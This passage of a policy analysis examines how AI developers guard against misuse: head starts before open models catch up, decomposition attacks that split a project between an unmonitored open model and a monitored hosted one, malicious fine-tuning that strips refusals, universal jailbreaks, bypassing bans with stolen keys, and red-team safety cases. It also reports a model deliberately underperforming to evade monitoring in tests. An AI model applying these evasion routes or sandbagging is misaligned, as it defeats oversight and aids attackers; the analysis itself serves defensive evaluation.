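Events since then partly support him. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. GLM-5.3 was released in August. In Anthropic's tests on the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

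But the defenders got a lot done in the roughly four months they had. Partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. When Uren called the debate moot in late June, GLM-5.3 was still about two months away, so the partners had time to find and fix more flaws.

Some outside evidence suggests that access made the difference. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may already have been better at finding flaws. The flaws they disclosed also may not all have been fixed.

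The value of the head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Suppose a software company needs 60 days to write a fix, and its customers take another 90 days to install it. A vulnerability found on the first day then stays open for about five months. With a six-month head start, the customers are safe a month before attackers get a comparable model, but with a four-month head start they are exposed for the last month. The difference between the lowest and highest estimates of the head start could therefore matter a lot.

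Fixes can even help attackers for a while, because the change to the code points to the flaw. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's page found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI can't solve this problem, so software companies that publish their fixes before shipping them will have to shorten the delay.

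Defenders can also use closed models to forecast what open models will be able to do. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated network with no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if open models follow 4 to 7 months later, one with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027.

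That forecast is rough. AISI warned in July that the gap it had measured didn't predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. The simulated network also had no security staff watching it, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which is sensible when they may have only a few months' warning.

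Biology is a harder case. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks, but nobody can immunize people against a new virus that quickly. Stockpiling protective equipment or strengthening controls on laboratory suppliers may take years, so a four-month head start would help little. AISI also cautions that its figures apply only to cyber abilities.

### Using both kinds of model

An attacker can combine a weaker open model that nobody monitors with a stronger hosted model that a provider does. He can have the open model plan and assemble the work, as in the decomposition attack that Brown and colleagues measured, and send the hosted model only the parts that the open one can't do.

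Better open models make such an attack harder to detect. Suppose a project has 100 parts and the hosted provider has a 5% chance of detecting each request.

| Parts the open model can do | Requests to the hosted model | Chance of a catch if d is 5% | Chance of a catch if d is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 80 | 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 95 | 5 | 23% | 5% |
| All 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

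The last column may be more realistic, because the attacker can remove anything revealing before he sends a question. But the parts he still needs help with are likely to be the hardest, and few honest customers may ask about those. A monitor that gives extra attention to very advanced questions in a dangerous field might then do better than 1%.

So the number of requests a project sends to the hosted model depends partly on which open models other companies have released. A project that once needed hundreds of answers from the hosted model may later need 20, even though the project and the monitor haven't changed. A provider that tested its monitors on projects of 100 requests would have to repeat the test whenever a much better open model appeared.

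At the same time, the hosted model contributes less. If the attacker's own model can do 95 of a task's 100 parts, the hosted model matters only if the other five are essential. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave no uplift when the helper was a strong open model. Mixed use is therefore most dangerous when the open model can plan and assemble the work but cannot do a few critical steps.

Detection across several companies would help only a little. Two hosted providers could compare records and discover that the same person sent each of them half of a project, but the open model produces no records to compare.

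### The case for releasing the weights

People who favour open models argue that defenders need them too. AISI lists several general benefits: users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it because the developer can't change or withdraw it. That permanence is an advantage for a hospital that has built its software around the model, even though it also makes misuse impossible to stop. Researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work.

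Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to a few closed companies. Saxe complains that governments and companies denied most defenders access to Mythos just as attackers got a nearly comparable model for free.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because attackers move faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics as quickly as a ransomware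 gang, which can do so in a week.

Both may be right, but about different defenders. A company with skilled engineers can start using a new model within days, while a hospital with old equipment may take months to install an ordinary update. Open release helps organisations like the company but exposes those like the hospital, and there are many more like the hospital.

Another argument for release is that a new model should be compared with the tools attackers already have. If a free model already gives the same help, one more adds very little. The bypass of Fable 5 looked harmless for the same reason once weaker models had matched its results. Wallace and colleagues call the added harm "differential harm". They gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights.

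The comparison is fair for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 7% more likely to succeed than the previous one. Every developer can truthfully say its own model adds little, yet after ten releases the attacker is about twice as likely to succeed. To prevent this, a developer also needs an absolute limit that applies no matter what others have published.

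The comparison also depends on how well closed models resist misuse. If anyone can jailbreak a hosted model without being caught, an equally capable open model adds less risk. When a provider improves its monitoring, its own model becomes safer, but an open model with the same abilities adds more risk relative to it.

### Testing a model that an attacker has retrained

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make it. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but that rate describes only the released version, which an attacker can modify. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and tested it, a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning.

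They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web while it worked. Its training data included expert material and laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another model. They trained the hacking version on security competition problems.

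OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The tests also had to determine whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had trained it for that task.

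OpenAI used its most effective training methods, which few attackers could match, so its answer to the first question is fairly convincing for 2025. The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't retrain those models the same way, and doing so might have improved them too.

A test like this can go out of date, however, and if a later test gives a worse result, the developer can't act on it. Attackers may get better training methods, or connect the model to tools that didn't exist when it was released. The closed models used as the standard have also improved, and Anthropic can no longer rule out that its own models could give meaningful help with dangerous biology. If open models reach the same level, a developer that repeats OpenAI's test may find that the answer to the first question is now yes.

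No general rule requires developers to run it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly covers certain closed models and no open ones, according to The Next Web. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. That gives defenders some extra time, but much less than the gap of several months between open and closed models.

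### Protections inside the weights

Greenblatt advises filtering dangerous biology out of a general model's training data. This advice applies to open models too, because removing a model's refusals can't give it knowledge it never had.

OpenAI did this only lightly for gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. The two then did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. This isn't very surprising, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

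O'Brien and colleagues tested much stricter filtering in their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and far better than models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering did not harm their other abilities.

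That attack used little compute, though. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 300 million tokens would need about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single modern AI chip could do that in about a day. The attacker OpenAI imagined could use thousands of times as much compute. He might have more trouble collecting enough dangerous text to train on, particularly if he isn't a biologist.

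An attacker may not need to retrain the model at all. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied dangerous information in the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. OpenAI also found that web browsing substantially improved its models' results on biology tests. Filtering therefore protects best against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, and much less against someone who can find the right documents and only needs help understanding them.

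Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because most of the knowledge a model needs to exploit a flaw is knowledge it needs to write and repair software.

Another approach is to train the model to resist later modification. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Researchers published promising results with such methods in 2024, but Qi and colleagues soon found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat these defenses. The developer has to prepare for every way of retraining the model, because an attacker can test as many as they like in private and needs only one that works. This approach therefore again requires worst-case robustness, and there is no monitor to compensate if the model lacks it.

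AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. For biology, strict filtering looks like the best approach so far, because attackers must at least gather the missing material themselves. For cyberattacks, early access for defenders is better supported by evidence than anything a developer can build into the weights.

### Stolen weights

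Someone who steals a closed model's weights escapes the provider's monitoring as completely as someone who downloads an open model, and can remove the refusals in the same way. The Russian-speaking group that tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed, but after a successful theft the provider would have no account to ban and no way to recall the model.

Theft differs from open release mainly in when attackers get the model and how many of them do. If the stolen model is the provider's newest, defenders don't get the head start of 4 to 7 months that they have with open models. Fewer attackers may have it, since a thief has reasons to keep it to himself and needs expensive computers to run it, but if he publishes it, anyone can get it. A provider that plans to rely on monitoring therefore also has to protect the weights, and to warn defenders quickly if someone steals them.

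## How to test whether the whole system is sufficient

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, 8.5% of attempts get past Astra's refusals. That figure doesn't measure how much work an attacker must do to get a harmful answer. Suppose two services have models with this failure rate, and the attacker has to start afresh for every answer, so he needs about 12 attempts for each one. On the first service, an attempt takes a minute and requires nothing else, so he can collect 100 answers in about 20 hours. The second service closes his account after every third attempt, and he needs a day to open a new one, so the same 100 answers take him about 13 months.

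OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its card for Astra both say that the jailbreak tests attack the model directly, without the classifiers and other safeguards that customers encounter, so the scores don't describe the whole service. The GPT-5.6 card also forecasts how often the model will break OpenAI's rules in real conversations. For harassment, the forecast is about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns. That is an average over ordinary users, few of whom are determined attackers.

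Testing whether detection makes up for jailbreaks requires attacking the complete service and recording the time, money and accounts used to get each harmful answer. The developer also needs to know how much of each is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this as the main difficulty, because a measurement can guide a decision to release a model only if the developer has linked a specific value to an acceptable level of risk.

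### A safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) shows how a developer could make that connection. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Some of the researchers work at AISI and one at Redwood Research.

The hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. It wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less expected harm than a chosen limit, measured for instance in deaths or dollars per year. It first argues that the model could exceed that limit only by helping novices carry out a particular kind of attack. A novice here is one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

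The service has trained refusals, input and output classifiers, and an identity check. It suspends users who keep sending suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

The evaluation starts with a set of harmful requests, written by specialists in the threat. The set covers each stage of the attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The specialists keep it from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the system to those requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it then has to show that it trained its safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real ones.

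A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Some members are contractors the developer hires for their skill at evading safeguards, and others take part in a public bounty programme. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for success. They shouldn't own shares in the developer, because they could lose money if a successful attack delayed a release. Red team members may reword a request, split it into parts, search the web, use other AI models or buy a jailbreak on a black market, as a novice could. They may also start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker would need answers in a particular order.

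The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Testers can submit an attempt every five minutes and learn its score. This makes their job easier than an attacker's, because a novice who gets a wrong answer may find out only after weeks of failed laboratory work. Clymer and colleagues discuss a more realistic version that penalises wrong submissions. That version stops working when testers repeat the exercise and already know the answers. Clymer and colleagues therefore also suggest giving testers the correct content in advance and checking whether they can get the model to produce it.

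Each tester's result is a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given amount of time. If every request needs a new trick, the curve climbs slowly. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, the curve stays near zero until then and rises steeply afterward. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of E(r), the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

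A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set in an afternoon, before the developer's daily update could block the method. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice can't use more than three answers a day, because practical work takes up the rest of the time. So in the test, the developer updates its safeguards after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several variants of each one and give them to different testers, to measure more reliably how well the updates work.

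The limit of three answers a day seems too favourable to the developer. A novice who expects the jailbreak to stop working tomorrow has good reason to ask all his questions today and save the answers. A test that blocks the jailbreak after three requests would miss this behaviour.

### A separate test for bans

In the main test, testers keep their accounts even when the service would have banned them. Instead, the developer tells them that they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. If the developer actually banned them, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would depend heavily on who happened to be locked out.

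A second red team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity check. If getting a replacement account takes a week and the service would have banned a tester four times, the developer adds four weeks to that tester's curve. The developer has to repeat this test only when it changes the identity check.

In this design, a ban delays an attacker but never stops him permanently. In Greenblatt's formula, the first ban ends the project. The safety case is more realistic for attackers who can replace their accounts, though it doesn't count arrests as reducing risk.

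The legal limits on the second red team are a bigger problem. Its members can't steal an API key or take over a verified account, so the developer has to ask experts how long such crimes would take. Criminals who attack AI services already use stolen keys. If an attacker can buy a key in an hour, four bans delay him by four hours instead of four weeks. The experts' guess then matters more than anything the red team measured.

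The two tests also have to use the same review speed. A real attacker would keep collecting answers while a flag waited for a reviewer, and a tester who is penalized as soon as the first flag appears loses that time. The penalty should start when the provider would have closed the account.

### From lost time to risk

Extra weeks protect the public only if some attackers give up or run out of time. Clymer and colleagues estimate how many would do so with what they call an uplift model. It starts from four quantities, which experts estimate:

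- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to spend
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it

The expected damage per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the protected assistant's uplift:

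U = R_post − R_none

(The published formula for R_none contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

Nobody can observe p_post, the success curve with safeguards in place, so the model derives it from p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant. If a novice makes Q useful requests per week, he needs r/Q weeks to make r requests of the unprotected assistant. With safeguards, he needs E(r) weeks more to get equally far:

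p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The safeguards therefore stretch the curve along the time axis, so a person who gives up after ten weeks stops at an earlier point on the original curve, where success is less likely. The model represents defences outside the service, such as faster software repairs, as reductions in the damage per success or the chance of success.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the chances of success are far too high for a real weapons project. Suppose 100 novices try each year, and each makes ten useful requests a week. Without safeguards, 100 requests take ten weeks. In the main test, the red team spends six weeks evading safeguards to get 100 requests answered. The service would have banned the team four times, and in the separate test, getting a new account takes one week. Safeguards therefore add ten weeks, six for evasion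 and four for replacing accounts. If the delay grows in proportion to the number of requests, any number of requests takes twice as long as it would without safeguards.

| Weeks a novice will spend | Novices per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 30 | 0% | 2% | 1% |
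| 20 | 15 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 40 | 5 | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.3** | **2.5** | **0.9** |

Each chance in the last column equals the chance in the unprotected column for half as much time. Someone who spends 20 weeks against the safeguards gets as far as he would have in ten weeks without them, so his chance is 2% instead of 6%. The 30 people willing to spend ten weeks would have made 100 requests of the unprotected assistant, but they give up after about 50 when the safeguards are in place.

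The unprotected assistant adds 2.2 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.6, so the safeguards remove almost three quarters of the added risk, even though the red team eventually got an answer to every request. If the safeguards had been judged only on whether testers could break the system, they would have failed completely.

### Where the model could go wrong

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. That would take some care, because each assumption can also understate the risk.

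| Assumption | When it would understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | The harm needs only a few answers |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | News of a jailbreak attracts more attackers |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks or the answers they got |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes a successful attack more damaging |
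| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | They skip questions that trigger a block or take them to another model |
| Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day | They collect as many as possible while a jailbreak works |

The distribution of patience, f(t), is probably the weakest input, because it comes from surveys of experts and red-teaming can't check it. If 20 of the 50 least patient novices in the example would really persist for 40 weeks, the uplift doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 successes a year. A developer whose limit was one success a year would have released the model on the first estimate and held it back on the second, with the same test results. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they advise caution whenever a safety case depends on its details. Making every guess pessimistic doesn't fully solve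 the problem, since a developer that raises too many false alarms will burden honest users.

A shared jailbreak causes a different kind of error. When one person publishes a universal jailbreak that the developer can't block, everyone's evasion time falls at once. In the example, the uplift would rise from 0.6 to 2.2 while the method worked. If there were a 10% chance of that lasting all year, the true expected uplift would be 0.76. A developer that measured E(r) in an ordinary month would miss both this increase and how bad the worst year could be. Correlation between attempts doesn't by itself distort an expected value, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

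Assuming that attackers never change their requests can even make a safeguarded assistant look safer than no assistant at all. Suppose the safeguards made everything take eight times as long. The formula would then give 0.05 successes a year, fewer than the 0.3 expected without the assistant. This would imply that releasing a dangerous model made the world safer, because attackers would keep wasting their time on it. Real attackers would go back to books and search engines, or to an open-weight model. A developer can correct the error by never letting the estimated chance of success fall below what the attacker could achieve with other tools, including the best open model.

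Red teams may not resemble real attackers either. The safety case requires testers who are more skilled, on average, than individual novices, and a developer can easily meet that requirement by hiring professionals. But a popular service has far more users than the developer has testers, so a user with an unusual idea may find a method that no professional tried. Once he shares it, other attackers need little skill to use it.

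The case also covers only lone novices, not governments or even small teams with several passports. That fits the companies' concern in 2025, which Stein-Perlman reported was about extremists, not states. An expert who needs ten answers would also have a very different success curve. A developer worried about any of these attackers needs a separate safety case for each group, with its own budget, requests and red team.

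Finally, the tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it does in normal use. Clymer and colleagues considered this safe to assume in 2025, partly because models didn't seem able to deceive testers reliably. OpenAI has since found that when tests pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI saw this only under adversarial conditions, so the finding doesn't show that Astra misled anyone on its own initiative. But a developer that relied on a model's poor score in a capability test would now need a better reason to trust that score.

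### Testing after release, with a deadline

Safeguards that were good enough at launch may not stay that way, because many more people then attack them and share what they find. In the safety case, the developer therefore keeps its red team working for as long as the model is available. The team looks for new methods on social media and black markets, as attackers do. Whenever the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

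The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls below what a novice might pay. Anthropic's top reward of $45,000 is more than a novice's whole budget, as the safety case defines a novice, so someone with only one such buyer would earn more by reporting a universal jailbreak to Anthropic. But a seller can sell the same jailbreak many times, and ten customers paying $5,000 each would bring in more than the reward.

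Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating a service whose safeguards suddenly fail. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears. Anyone in the middle of an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed the unprotected assistant allows. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because weapons projects are slow. Both figures are only illustrations, since the month is an arbitrary choice and the three months depend on the simulation's settings.

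The simulation measures how soon attackers succeed, but the developer can only stop them from getting more answers. At three answers a day, a novice would have about 90 after a month, nearly all of the 100 in Greenblatt's example, and he would keep them after the developer closed the service. If he ignored the assumed limit and asked everything at once, he could have all 100 on the first day. The deadline should therefore depend on how soon an attacker can collect the answers he needs, which may be long before he can use them.

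Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. They also say their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm.

Developers have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or about 80 chips running for a year. It planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people reported. Anthropic promised to begin temporary fixes immediately after confirming a jailbreak in its most severe class, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This promise is weaker than the deadline in the safety case because it doesn't set a time by which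 the work must be finished.

### A shared procedure for developers

The safety case follows a more general procedure that AISI had published in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they are good enough.
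4. Plan how to reassess them regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

In the second step, AISI divides safeguards into three groups. "System safeguards", such as classifiers, stop a user from getting harmful help. "Access safeguards", such as identity checks, keep attackers off the service. "Maintenance safeguards", such as jailbreak bounties, keep the other two working. With this division, a developer that has tested only its classifiers can see what is missing. AISI also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it, and sees value in publishing the justification with sensitive details removed.

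The procedure doesn't include a pass mark. A developer could complete all five steps with a vague requirement and weak evidence, and it would be up to an outside reviewer to notice. The uplift model is one way to add a number, but that number depends on all the guesses that go into the model. AISI's document also doesn't cover model theft.

GovAI, a research organisation, goes further in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including their false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. Separate judgements would have been useful at Anthropic, where the biological filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months,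 a gap that a test of the public service would not have revealed.

### Rating a single jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for jailbreaks that it began developing after the Fable 5 suspension. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Gives nothing beyond existing tools |
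| Breadth | Works on many targets and types of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works within a try or two and needs little skill | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum determines the level, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

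If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw. For the same reason, a jailbreak's score can fall when a competitor releases a better open model, even if the developer has fixed nothing.

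The Fable 5 bypass would presumably also get CJS-0 under this rule, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives that result. A reviewer would have to try the method on harder tasks than Amazon's before assigning that rating.

The scale has a larger gap for a provider that relies on catching people, because none of its axes measures how likely the provider is to notice someone using the jailbreak. If one jailbreak triggered a flag nearly every time and an otherwise identical one never did, they would get the same score, although the first might yield three answers before a ban and the second could yield thousands. A fifth axis could record how many answers testers obtained before the service would have banned them.

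### Results from 2026

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 comes closest to measuring effort. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. An effort curve for this test would show few or no answers for six hours and then answers to every request. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

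Six hours of work by government specialists might equal months for a novice. But a novice who obtained the finished method would have skipped that work. Only detection and bans could then have slowed him down, and the six-hour figure doesn't account for any delay they would cause.

Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. This figure describes the complete service, but it is hard to interpret because a provider can block ten times as much by lowering its threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards inconvenience honest users. The figure also doesn't show how much harmful activity the safeguards missed.

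In the same card, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards will still prevent the harm if an attacker completes one step. It bases this on its analysis of how attacks in biology and cybersecurity work. A system test could check the claim by asking testers to complete a whole chain and recording where they get stuck.

For Astra, OpenAI tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. The test scenarios involved self-harm and violence, and no single message revealed what the user intended. Astra responded more safely than earlier models. This is useful evidence about memory across conversations, but it measures how safely the model replied, not whether the service would have identified someone trying to hide a project.

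Anthropic had better results with Fable 5. It still knew of no universal jailbreak when it announced the model's return, so for the testers who took part, the flat part of the effort curve covers at least the thousands of hours of testing before launch. CAISI's praise for the safeguards is harder to use, because Anthropic relayed it without saying how many hours testers spent or what share of attacks succeeded.

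None of these results shows how many harmful answers an attacker gets before a ban, or what he has to spend to come back. The best public evidence on both comes from individual cases, such as the biology platform whose operator returned within days, and from counts of banned accounts. Neither is enough to estimate the penalty that the safety case adds for each ban. GovAI found the same gap across the field, concluding that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and don't address every part of the system, including access controls and monitoring after release.

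In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, declined to say which combination of safeguards works best, because researchers were still working out how to measure the safeguards' resistance to new attacks.

A provider could fill much of the gap with one experiment. It could give each of 20 testers $30,000, the upper limit of a novice's budget, and eight weeks to get a set of harmful requests answered on the live service. The testers would use ordinary accounts, and the reviewers would not be warned. The provider would then report how many answers each tester got before the first ban, how long each replacement account took to get, and how many answers each tester had at the end. Attackers could use these figures to choose the weakest service, so a provider might show the details only to AISI or CAISI and publish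 a summary.
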